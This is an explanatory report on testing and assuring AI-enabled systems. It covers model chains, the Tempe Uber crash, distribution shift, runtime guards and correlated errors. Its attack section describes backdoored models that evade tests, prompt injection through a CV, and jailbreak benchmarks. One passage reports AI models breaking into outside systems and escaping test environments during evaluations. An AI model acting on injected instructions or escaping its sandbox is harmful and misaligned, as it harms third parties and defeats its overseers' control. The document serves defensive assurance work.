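Wu and colleagues split the later model's error, beyond the lowest achievable, into three parts:

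excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error arises when the earlier model's output lacks information that the later model needs, such as accurate depth for distant cars. Approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to use the improved input, and estimation error arises when it has too little training data to learn to use that input. An update that makes the earlier model more accurate can still increase any of these errors. A team that upgrades one model therefore has to retest every model that depends on it, even after retraining those models.

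### Chains of language models

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment directly, and the evidence from later work with language models is mixed. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) examines systems that call language models several times for one task, for example to write, criticise and revise an answer. It reports that in many cases the whole system improves as each module improves. Choosing different models for different modules changed performance by up to 100%.

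*AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) reports that the same approach failed when language models were used to design chips that work with light. The researchers picked the best-scoring model for each step, but the whole process didn't succeed more often. The step that selects components did worse than in any workflow that used a single model throughout. The researchers think that switching models broke the continuity between steps. In several trials, the selection model couldn't fit the previous model's output into a template and produced a file with incorrect data fields. A format check might catch some of those errors, but it wouldn't catch the visitor missing from the tracker's list.

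Delays also accumulate across components. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), a study of systems in commercial use, describes three models that took 150, 30 and 20 seconds to start. When they were started together, the wait was about 180 seconds, 30 more than the slowest model's start time, because one model needed another's results before it could answer. Measuring each model's speed and error rate did not reveal such problems, so the engineers had to build additional monitoring that followed each request through the whole chain.

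### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

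The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class (a vehicle generally follows its lane) and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
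|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

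The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, although those positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. The software delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, braking within the limit could not prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

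Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. The software also capped the rate of increase in braking at 5 metres per second cubed. Braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The seconds lost to wrong path predictions probably mattered more.

Uber later ran its own simulation, using the sensor data from the crash and newer software that kept the tracking history when an object's class changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software included other changes too, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

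### Learned, programmed and organisational causes

The NTSB does not divide the causes into learned and programmed ones, but its account allows a rough division.

The changing classifications came from the perception software, which presumably included learned components. They need not have been fatal by themselves, because the car detected an object throughout, and the object's successive positions showed that it was crossing the road.

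Programmers or designers chose the rest of the behaviour. They decided that the software would discard the tracking history, treat unknown objects as stationary, delay braking, and not brake hard if that would only soften a crash. They also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the software seems to have worked largely as designed, so it might have passed much of its verification and still failed validation.

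The history rule would have done little harm with a classifier whose output stayed the same, much as the warehouse tracker works well with steady boxes. A programmer could have found the problem at a desk by giving the path prediction a moving object whose class kept changing. Uber's road testing had not led to a fix, although its cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road and the driving system. She was streaming a video and had spent 34% of the time in motion looking down. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators weakly and doing too little to keep them attentive, which the NTSB attributes to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB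 also cites Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian, who was impaired and crossed away from a crosswalk.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo ran simulations that assumed ideal sensors and covered 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

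The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. Another developer has since bought Uber's self-driving unit, and NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed on 26 April 2024.

### Assumptions that nobody shared

In the warehouse, the tracker's programmers assumed that the detector would draw a box around a visible person in every picture, but the detector's developers never promised that. Ozkaya, Grace Lewis and Stephany Bellomo held interviews about such mismatches as part of a 2021 SEI study. They count an incorrect assumption as a mismatch only if it has a negative consequence.

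They identified the information that would have prevented each mismatch, sorted it into seven categories with 34 attributes, and checked the result with a survey. They combined this with published research to design seven kinds of machine-readable description. These cover the system's task and purpose, the raw data, the training data, the trained model, the development environment, the production environment and the production data.

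The warehouse detector's description could state that the detector sometimes misses a visible person in one picture out of three. A program could compare this with the tracker's need for three boxes in a row and warn the team before the vehicle moves. Writing and updating these descriptions would add work, particularly after retraining.

The study is better evidence of the kinds of information that teams fail to share than of how often this causes failures. The researchers assume that sharing information would have prevented each mismatch, which may be too optimistic because a team can describe only what it has measured. For example, a team that tests its detector on single images won't know that its detections flicker between video frames.

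## Exposure to changing conditions, attackers and heavy use

Even a team that shares all its assumptions has tested its vehicle in one warehouse, over a few weeks, among people who wanted it to work. Once the vehicle is in service, the warehouse changes, someone may try to make it fail, and it encounters far more people than it did in testing.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers used to train or test a model and the data the model meets in use. The National Academies give three causes in their 2025 report:

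- **Gaps in the training data.** The system enters a part of its operating conditions that the data covered poorly. A robot trained to grasp objects, for example, succeeds far less often when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes.
- **Simulated training data.** Teams often simulate rare and dangerous scenes because real examples are hard to collect, but simulated pictures differ from the ones a camera takes.
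- **A change in the mix of cases.** Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. This often happens when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts an imaging system that learned from patients at a university hospital.

A change in the mix is easy to overlook because nothing new appears. Suppose the detector misses 0.05% of upright people and 2% of crouching people, and 2% of the people it meets are crouching. Its overall miss rate is

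0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.089%

which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. The warehouse then moves its small parts to the bottom shelves, and 10% of the people are now crouching. The miss rate rises to 0.245%, or about 1 in 400, although nobody has touched the detector. A team that recorded its results by posture can work this out without any new tests, as long as the two separate miss rates still hold. A team that recorded only the overall figure has to test again.

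The braking rule also depends on its surroundings. It assumes a dry floor, on which the vehicle slows at 2 metres per second squared. If a wet floor halves that rate, the braking distance at top speed doubles to 2 metres, which uses up the whole margin, and the vehicle stops just as it reaches the person. The engineer can calculate this because the floor's effect is a single number in the braking formula, but she has no formula for how a film of dust on the lens affects the detector. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, lists dirty sensors and updates to sensor software among the causes of distribution shift, and calls detecting such shifts a major challenge.

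### Objects that nobody has seen before

In an open world, new kinds of object appear even while the system stays within its operating conditions. Even in a warehouse, which is more orderly than a city street, suppliers bring in new trolleys and packaging. The National Academies argue that a safety-critical system in an open world has to recognise that an object is new and respond suitably, and that its team has to keep adapting it. For a new type of trolley, the team would need pictures for training and others for verification. Retraining the detector could break cases that used to work, and the team might also have to change the braking rule.

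The National Academies explain that new objects are hard to recognise because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of an object with its representations of familiar objects. If people and pallets in the training pictures always differ in outline, the network can tell them apart without learning anything about feet. Suppose a new trolley hides all but the feet of the worker pushing it. The network may represent the trolley and the worker exactly as it represents a stack of pallets, in which case the novelty detector won't flag anything unusual. More varied training data makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

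Format checks protect conventional programs from many unplanned inputs, but they don't catch a picture of the new trolley, because the picture's format is valid.

### A measured decline

Hospitals are a good place to measure distribution shift because they record each patient's outcome. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during that time.

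The table compares results before deployment with those from the seventh month onwards. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with what happened. It should be about 1, and a lower value means the predictions were too extreme.

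| System | AUROC before | AUROC after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D, adverse outcome within 30 days | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

System D ranked 14% of patient pairs in the wrong order before deployment and 21% later. In systems A and B, the slope fell to 0.88 and 0.86 in the first six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would therefore have noticed the problem late.

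The patients seem to have changed less than the hospital's data. The slope fell most when inputs were missing or late, for instance because a laboratory result was pending, and the decline had little to do with changes in patient demographics. These associations don't prove what caused the decline.

The study has one author, covers one organisation and doesn't name the systems. Some of the decline may also come from the systems' success. If a ward team acts on a correct warning and prevents a transfer to intensive care, the warning counts as an error. Kopanitsa acknowledges that using a model can influence the outcomes hospitals record, but the analysis doesn't separate out this effect.

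Other studies also find declines of varying size. An AI agent that searched 884 clinical notes for side effects between May and July 2025 did worse than it had on older records. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* attributes this to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases. A model that predicts deaths after surgery lost only a little accuracy, according to *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set got worse over time. It treats such decline as a risk, not a certainty, and warns that the 91% figure isn't an estimate of how many deployed tools will get worse.

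A team can't tell from tests before release which of these cases its system will resemble, so it has to keep measuring performance after release. In a hospital, the true outcomes may not be known for weeks.

### Where attackers can get in

Changes in a warehouse cause failures by accident, whereas an attacker searches for them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. They classify attacks partly by what the attacker can control. Applied to the warehouse, the main points of entry are these:

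| Point of entry | What an attacker might influence | Extra work for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures or labels that the detector learns from | Trace where the data came from and check it for tampering |
| Model supply | A model that the team gets from someone else | Check the supplier and the file, and look for hidden behaviour |
| Inputs | What the camera sees or a user types | Test with inputs designed to cause errors |
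| Retrieved documents | Emails, files or web pages that a language model reads | Test whether their text can redirect the model |
| Tools | Actions that an agent can take | Test what a misled agent could do with each one |

Model supply is the hardest of these to test. Someone can build a model that passes ordinary tests because it behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that testers can't try all possible triggers. Vassilev and colleagues add that hidden behaviour can survive further training, including safety training, and that organisations using a model may not be able to audit its weights as they could open-source code. A team that can't find a trigger by testing has to rely partly on evidence about who made the model and how.

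An AI-enabled system also needs the usual security work, because it still has passwords, networks and servers. An attacker who can log in to the warehouse's server, for example, doesn't need to fool the detector. The National Academies found that such traditional threats frequently outweigh the new ones.

### Why ordinary failure rates don't apply to attacks

A failure rate is an average over the inputs a system receives, and an attacker can choose different inputs. Suppose the agent that reorders packing materials reads emails from suppliers and mishandles 1 in 1,000. A certain kind of wording always misleads it, but appears in only 1 in 100,000 ordinary emails. If the team tests the agent on 2,995 ordinary emails, the chance that any of them contains the wording is only 3%. An attacker who knows about the wording can use it in every email, and the agent will mishandle all of them.

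Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The sample-size formula also applies to attackers. A tester needs 299 tests without a failure to support a 1% limit on the failure rate, and an attacker needs about as many attempts to break a system that fails exactly 1% of the time.

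To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts to 5%, the team must keep the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 5,850 or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 17,500 simulated attacks without a success. The result covers only attackers who use the same kinds of attacks as the testers.

Real attackers learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 68 attempts, compared with 299 if the chance stays at 1%. But attempts may all fail for the same reason, and the team can limit how many an attacker gets. If the system blocks each sender after ten failed attempts at a fixed 1%, a sender has about a 10% chance of getting through, but an attacker with 30 addresses can still make 300 attempts.

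### What robustness benchmarks measure

RobustBench, a public benchmark for image classifiers, measures how many pictures a model still classifies correctly when an automated attacker makes small changes to them. In its best-known test, which uses small photographs, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The National Academies reported in 2025 that, despite years of progress, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70%. The leading models correctly classify more than 90% of the unaltered photographs.

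The 70% figure can't be applied to the warehouse detector because the benchmark assumes a different kind of attacker. The benchmark's attacker has full access to the model, which a real one may not have, but can make only tiny changes to the picture, whereas someone in the warehouse could change the scene itself.

Vassilev and colleagues list several benchmarks for language models, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which test whether users can get around a model's restrictions, and AgentDojo, which tests whether text returned by a tool can hijack an agent. A model that does well on these benchmarks may still be vulnerable to attacks they don't include. Vassilev and colleagues write that new defences often appear very powerful but soon prove weak against unforeseen attacks. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, which is slow and difficult work.

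Hardening a model can also make it less accurate or less fair, so the team has to weigh the gain in resistance against any loss on ordinary inputs.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a language model follow instructions in text it should treat as data. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score a CV that contains an instruction to approve the candidate.

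Conventional software has a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text that someone enters on a web page reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

Vassilev and colleagues say that prompt injection and SQL injection have a similar underlying flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the two also have a similar fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark parts of the text as data, or train the model to give priority to certain instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.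 He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises against using one if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

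The two sources agree on the cause, and Vassilev and colleagues also say that current defences don't give full protection. They differ mainly over whether the comparison helps. The NCSC's distinction seems more useful for verification. An engineer can check a program for SQL injection by finding every database query and confirming that each is parameterised. The list of queries is finite, and the check remains valid however clever the attacker is. She has no such list for prompt injection. She can try many attacks and count the successes, but she then faces all the difficulties of estimating a failure rate under attack. A filter that blocks suspicious phrases doesn't solve this, since an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

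The difference may shrink if someone invents a model that separates instructions from data, though David C says this "may never" happen. SQL injection also took a long time to control. People first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, years after a good defence was available. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without allowing for prompt injection.

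### A million uses a day

At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a system used 100 times a day makes about one error every 100 days, while a system used a million times a day makes about 100 errors a day. To reduce that to one error a day, the team needs to lower the error rate to 1 in a million. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million tests without an error. This is a hundred times as much evidence as the less used system needs, even if both run the same model.

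Heavy use also exposes a system to rarer inputs. If a system handles a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million type of request will arrive about once a day, but a test set of 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of including it.

The errors may also fall on the same kinds of people everywhere, because each copy of a model has the same weaknesses. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. When researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, it had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Results may have differed at other hospitals, but the hospitals couldn't have relied on the model's errors cancelling out, as errors might among many doctors who each make different mistakes.

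Heavy use also multiplies failures in conventional software, since a bug in a popular program reaches every user. It can help a team study errors, because 100 errors a day quickly provide plenty of examples. But somebody has to notice them, and a wrong answer from a language model can look just like a right one.

### What tools and permissions add

The harm a system does each day depends on three quantities:

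expected harm = uses × error rate × average harm per error

Giving a model tools and permissions increases the harm each error can do. Suppose the warehouse company runs its language model at many sites, and the model makes 100 errors a day. If the model only explains why vehicles stopped, and each wrong explanation wastes a minute, the company loses 100 minutes a day. If the model can place orders, and each mistaken order costs $200, the company loses $20,000 a day. If the model can raise the vehicles' speed limit, one error could injure someone. The error rate is the same in all three cases, but the company needs stronger evidence of reliability before it lets the model change the speed limit than before it lets the model explain stops.

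A system's worst-case behavior matters more than its average behavior when an attacker is involved. David C writes that when a model can call tools, prompt injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to those tools.

The amount of testing grows with each combination of text source and tool. If an agent reads emails, delivery notes, web pages and chat messages, and has six tools, there are 24 combinations of source and tool that an attacker could exploit. At 299 simulated attacks each, testing them all takes 7,176 attempts. A seventh tool adds 1,196.

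Removing permissions therefore reduces the testing needed as well as limiting harm. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent reading a supplier's email could propose a delivery date but not change a speed limit. Ordinary code can enforce the rule, and engineers can verify that code in the same way as the braking rule.

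### When testing itself does harm

Testing an agent with real tools can also affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet while the prompt stated that they weren't. Just over a week earlier, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

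The team also has to verify the test environment, and sampling past tests may not be enough. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one affected run.

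## Guards, fallbacks and limits on operation

Testing alone rarely shows that a learned component is reliable enough for a dangerous job, so a team can avoid relying on it for safety and focus on verifying the parts around it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for treating the learned component as an untrusted black box and adding a runtime guard, a separate component that checks its output during operation and can block or replace it. In the engineering tradition they come from, people trust a critical component only when they understand its behaviour almost completely, and nobody understands a trained network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". They think trying to make the model itself trustworthy is intrinsically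 difficult and typically provides little credible assurance.

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* by Winther and Fredriksen (2025) gives the example of a car that can use AI to adjust its speed to the traffic, provided that a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI does something odd, the car may brake needlessly. This is a nuisance, so the team needs much less evidence than if the error were dangerous. The safety argument also still holds after the AI is retrained, because it doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. But the team has to build the monitoring and show that the AI can't interfere with the safety system.

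In the warehouse, the guard could be a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead and passes it to the braking rule. The vehicle would then have stopped for the visitor whose detection box kept flickering, because the scanner doesn't need to recognise her as a person to measure how far away she is.

### A guard that needs AI

The scanner also stops the vehicle for pallets, which it has to approach to collect. The team might solve this by keeping people out of the loading bays and switching the scanner off there. That wouldn't work for a car on a motorway, where braking hard for every plastic bag would eventually cause a rear-end collision. Telling a bag from a child takes the kind of perception that engineers build by training. Uber's software in Tempe waited a second before braking, partly because its engineers were worried about false alarms, and engineers using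 radar with simple rules would also have to choose between false alarms and late braking.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept the objection. In their 2025 paper, they say that perception is difficult to provide without AI, so a guard may have to use AI that differs from the main system's. They also say in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by a learned component.

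Open-ended language is even harder to check. When the language model explains why a vehicle stopped, a conventional program can check that the aisle exists and that the time matches the log, but not whether the explanation is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", but the team would have to demonstrate this by testing, and would then have to retest two learned components after every change.

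The case for safe use is therefore strongest where the danger depends on a few quantities, such as speed and distance, that ordinary sensors can measure. In other cases, the team still needs evidence about the AI itself, though perhaps less than if the AI ran without these protections.

### The Simplex design, step by step

Simplex is an established design for guarding a controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller to fall back on, and a decision module that monitors the system and switches between them.

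Suppose the company adds a learned planner that chooses the vehicle's speed and steering to get through the aisles faster. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned planner proposes a command, such as speeding up slightly.
2. The safe controller, a few lines of ordinary code, produces its own command, which is always to brake in a straight line.
3. The monitor reads the vehicle's speed and the scanner's distance to the nearest object.
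4. The switching rule works out where the planner's command could leave the vehicle a tenth of a second later. If the safe controller could still stop in time from there, the planner's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

The last step has to account for how the vehicle could move next. At 1 metre per second, the braking threshold is 1.75 metres, so a vehicle 1.8 metres from a person is still outside it. But if the vehicle can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, then a tenth of a second later it may be moving at 1.1 metres per second and have covered another 0.105 metres. The threshold at the new speed is about 1.85 metres, so the safe controller has to take over at 1.96 metres.

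The safe controller can't do the planner's job and doesn't need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, since engineers give up performance in the fallback to get behaviour they can analyse. Braking is an easy fallback to analyse, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, therefore uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

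Where the system has no other safety function, Winther and Fredriksen list what the team must show:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The fallback can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the fallback to fail.

The third item on the list is easy to overlook. If the planner and the safe controller share a computer, a planner that uses up all the memory could disable the brakes. None of the items concerns how good the planner is. The design can also help against attackers. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies it to drones, where the switch responds to a breach of the safety limits whether a fault or an attack caused it.

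*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the fallback during operation instead of verifying it in advance, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. This guarantee depends on the proof describing the aircraft correctly.

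Designs also differ on what happens after the fallback takes over. In the traditional version, it stays in control forever, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, presents a version that can return control to the neural network and retrain it. If the warehouse vehicle switched to the fallback and back at the same distance, it might lurch between driving and braking, so the team would probably return control only at a larger distance, say 3 metres.

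The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false alarm in 1 check out of 100,000 causes a needless stop about every 2.8 hours. The monitor will also overrule the planner when the planner is right, for example in predicting that a worker is about to step aside. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor limits how clever the AI can be.

### Narrower conditions and fewer permissions

A team can also reduce what it has to demonstrate by restricting what the system does. Bloomfield and Rushby list limiting the operating conditions as one way to place less trust in learned perception. If the vehicle works only in the two brightest of the four light levels, the number of test combinations falls from 240 to 120 and the labeling time from 80 hours to 40. Closing aisles to pedestrians reduces the number of people the detector can miss, although it doesn't change the detector's miss rate.

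Each restriction needs something to enforce it. A light sensor and a little code can stop the vehicle in a dim aisle, and an ordinary position check can keep it out of a closed one. The vehicle is also already restricted to working only around adults on foot. This is much harder to enforce, because the system would have to recognise a child or a wheelchair user, and the detector may detect those people poorly.

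A language model can be limited to certain parts of a job. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes an agent for structural analysis at an aerospace manufacturer. The language model reads the documented procedure, inspects the data and chooses the processing steps. Verified engineering programs do the calculations, and an engineer reviews the plan and signs off the result. The agent handled four input changes, including different units, that would have broken a conventional script, and its results were correct in all ten runs.

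Ten runs without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. Dividing the work between an agent and a verified program also leaves a source of error, because the agent writes the code that prepares the program's data. If that code supplies a load in the wrong units, the verified program will calculate the wrong stress.

### Handing over to a person

The engineer is meant to catch such mistakes, but Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that removing the mundane tasks can leave people with an exhausting supervisory role.

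Handover during operation also takes time. If a person who wasn't paying attention needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the warehouse vehicle travels 20 metres at top speed, and a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 200 metres. The vehicle should therefore stop before calling for help, so that its safety doesn't depend on how quickly anyone responds. Uber's car in Tempe instead delayed braking, partly to let the operator take over.

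Reviewing outputs afterwards is less urgent but tedious. If the language model writes 1,000 explanations a day, reading each for 30 seconds takes more than eight hours. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer finds about one error a day at best and may soon stop reading closely. The team can send the reviewer only the explanations with low confidence scores, as long as low scores accompany errors.

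The team can measure the reviewer's performance by planting known errors and counting how many are found. A reviewer who finds 90% of the planted errors may find a smaller share of the model's own errors, which tend to sound plausible.

### The arithmetic of a second detector

Any guard raises the same question of how often it fails on the particular cases that the main component gets wrong. Say the detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and the team adds a second learned detector as a guard, which misses 1 person in 100. If the misses are independent, the guard also misses 1 in 100 of the people the detector missed, and the pair fails in

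1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 encounters

If the guard instead misses a fifth of the people the detector missed, perhaps because both do badly with grey coats, the pair fails in

1/1,000 × 1/5 = 1 in 5,000 encounters

The second pair fails twenty times as often, but testing the guard on its own wouldn't reveal the difference. The guard can still miss 1 person in 100 overall, because the detector misses too few people to change the guard's average miss rate much.

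To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses at most 1 in 100 of the detector's misses, the team needs about 300 detector misses, all caught by the guard. The detector misses once per 1,000 encounters, so collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the pair directly against the equivalent limit of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters also takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. In general, if the detector misses a share *p* of people and the guard misses a share *q* of those, testing the guard takes 3/*q* detector misses at 1/*p* encounters each, which is the same 3/(*pq*) encounters needed to test the pair.

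A guard can therefore make the vehicle much safer without reducing the amount of ordinary testing needed to show that it is safe. Exposing a poor guard takes less testing. A guard that fails to catch a fifth of the detector's misses has only a 4% chance of catching 14 in a row, so about 14,000 encounters will probably reveal the problem.

Testers could save effort by staging dim scenes with crouching people, made hard enough that the detector misses 1 person in 10. They would then collect 300 misses in about 3,000 encounters. The result carries over to real use only if the staged misses resemble real ones. The laser scanner will do very well in dim scenes because it supplies its own light, but if most real misses are people half hidden by a rack, the rack may block the laser too.

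The other way is to analyse the guard. An engineer can read the scanner's code and use the scanner's height and range to work out what it will miss, such as somebody lying below the beam. The team can then concentrate its tests on those cases. A second neural network offers little to analyse, so the team can only count misses. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that testing can't feasibly establish that diverse components fail independently.

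### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers hoped for independent failures long before they used learned components. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more fail on the same input about 3 times in a million.

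In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

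If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The pairs varied widely. Version 8, from one university, failed 323 times. The table shows how well four versions from the other university would have guarded it.

| Guard | Guard's own failures in a million tests | Failures shared with version 8 |
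|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 |
| Version 26 | 883 | 110 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 |
| Version 16 | 62 | 0 |

Version 8 failed 323 tests. Version 20 failed all of those tests too, so it would have been no help as a guard for version 8. Version 22 failed ten times as often as version 20 overall, but it passed 287 of the 323. A team choosing a guard by failure rate alone would have preferred version 20.

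Some of the shared faults came from shared misunderstandings. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small problem, and that most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than we would predict by assuming that versions fail independently.

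Conventional programs can also have correlated failures, but engineers can look for the causes. Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults and corrected them. When two networks both miss a visitor in a grey coat, nobody can trace the failure to specific faults and correct them in the same way.

Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote if the system has a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. This safeguard fails only when both programs are wrong in the same way.

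According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with N-version programming again. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share its errors.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, a majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

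A second model from a different supplier may still make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, which is a problem for a team that wants two accurate models.

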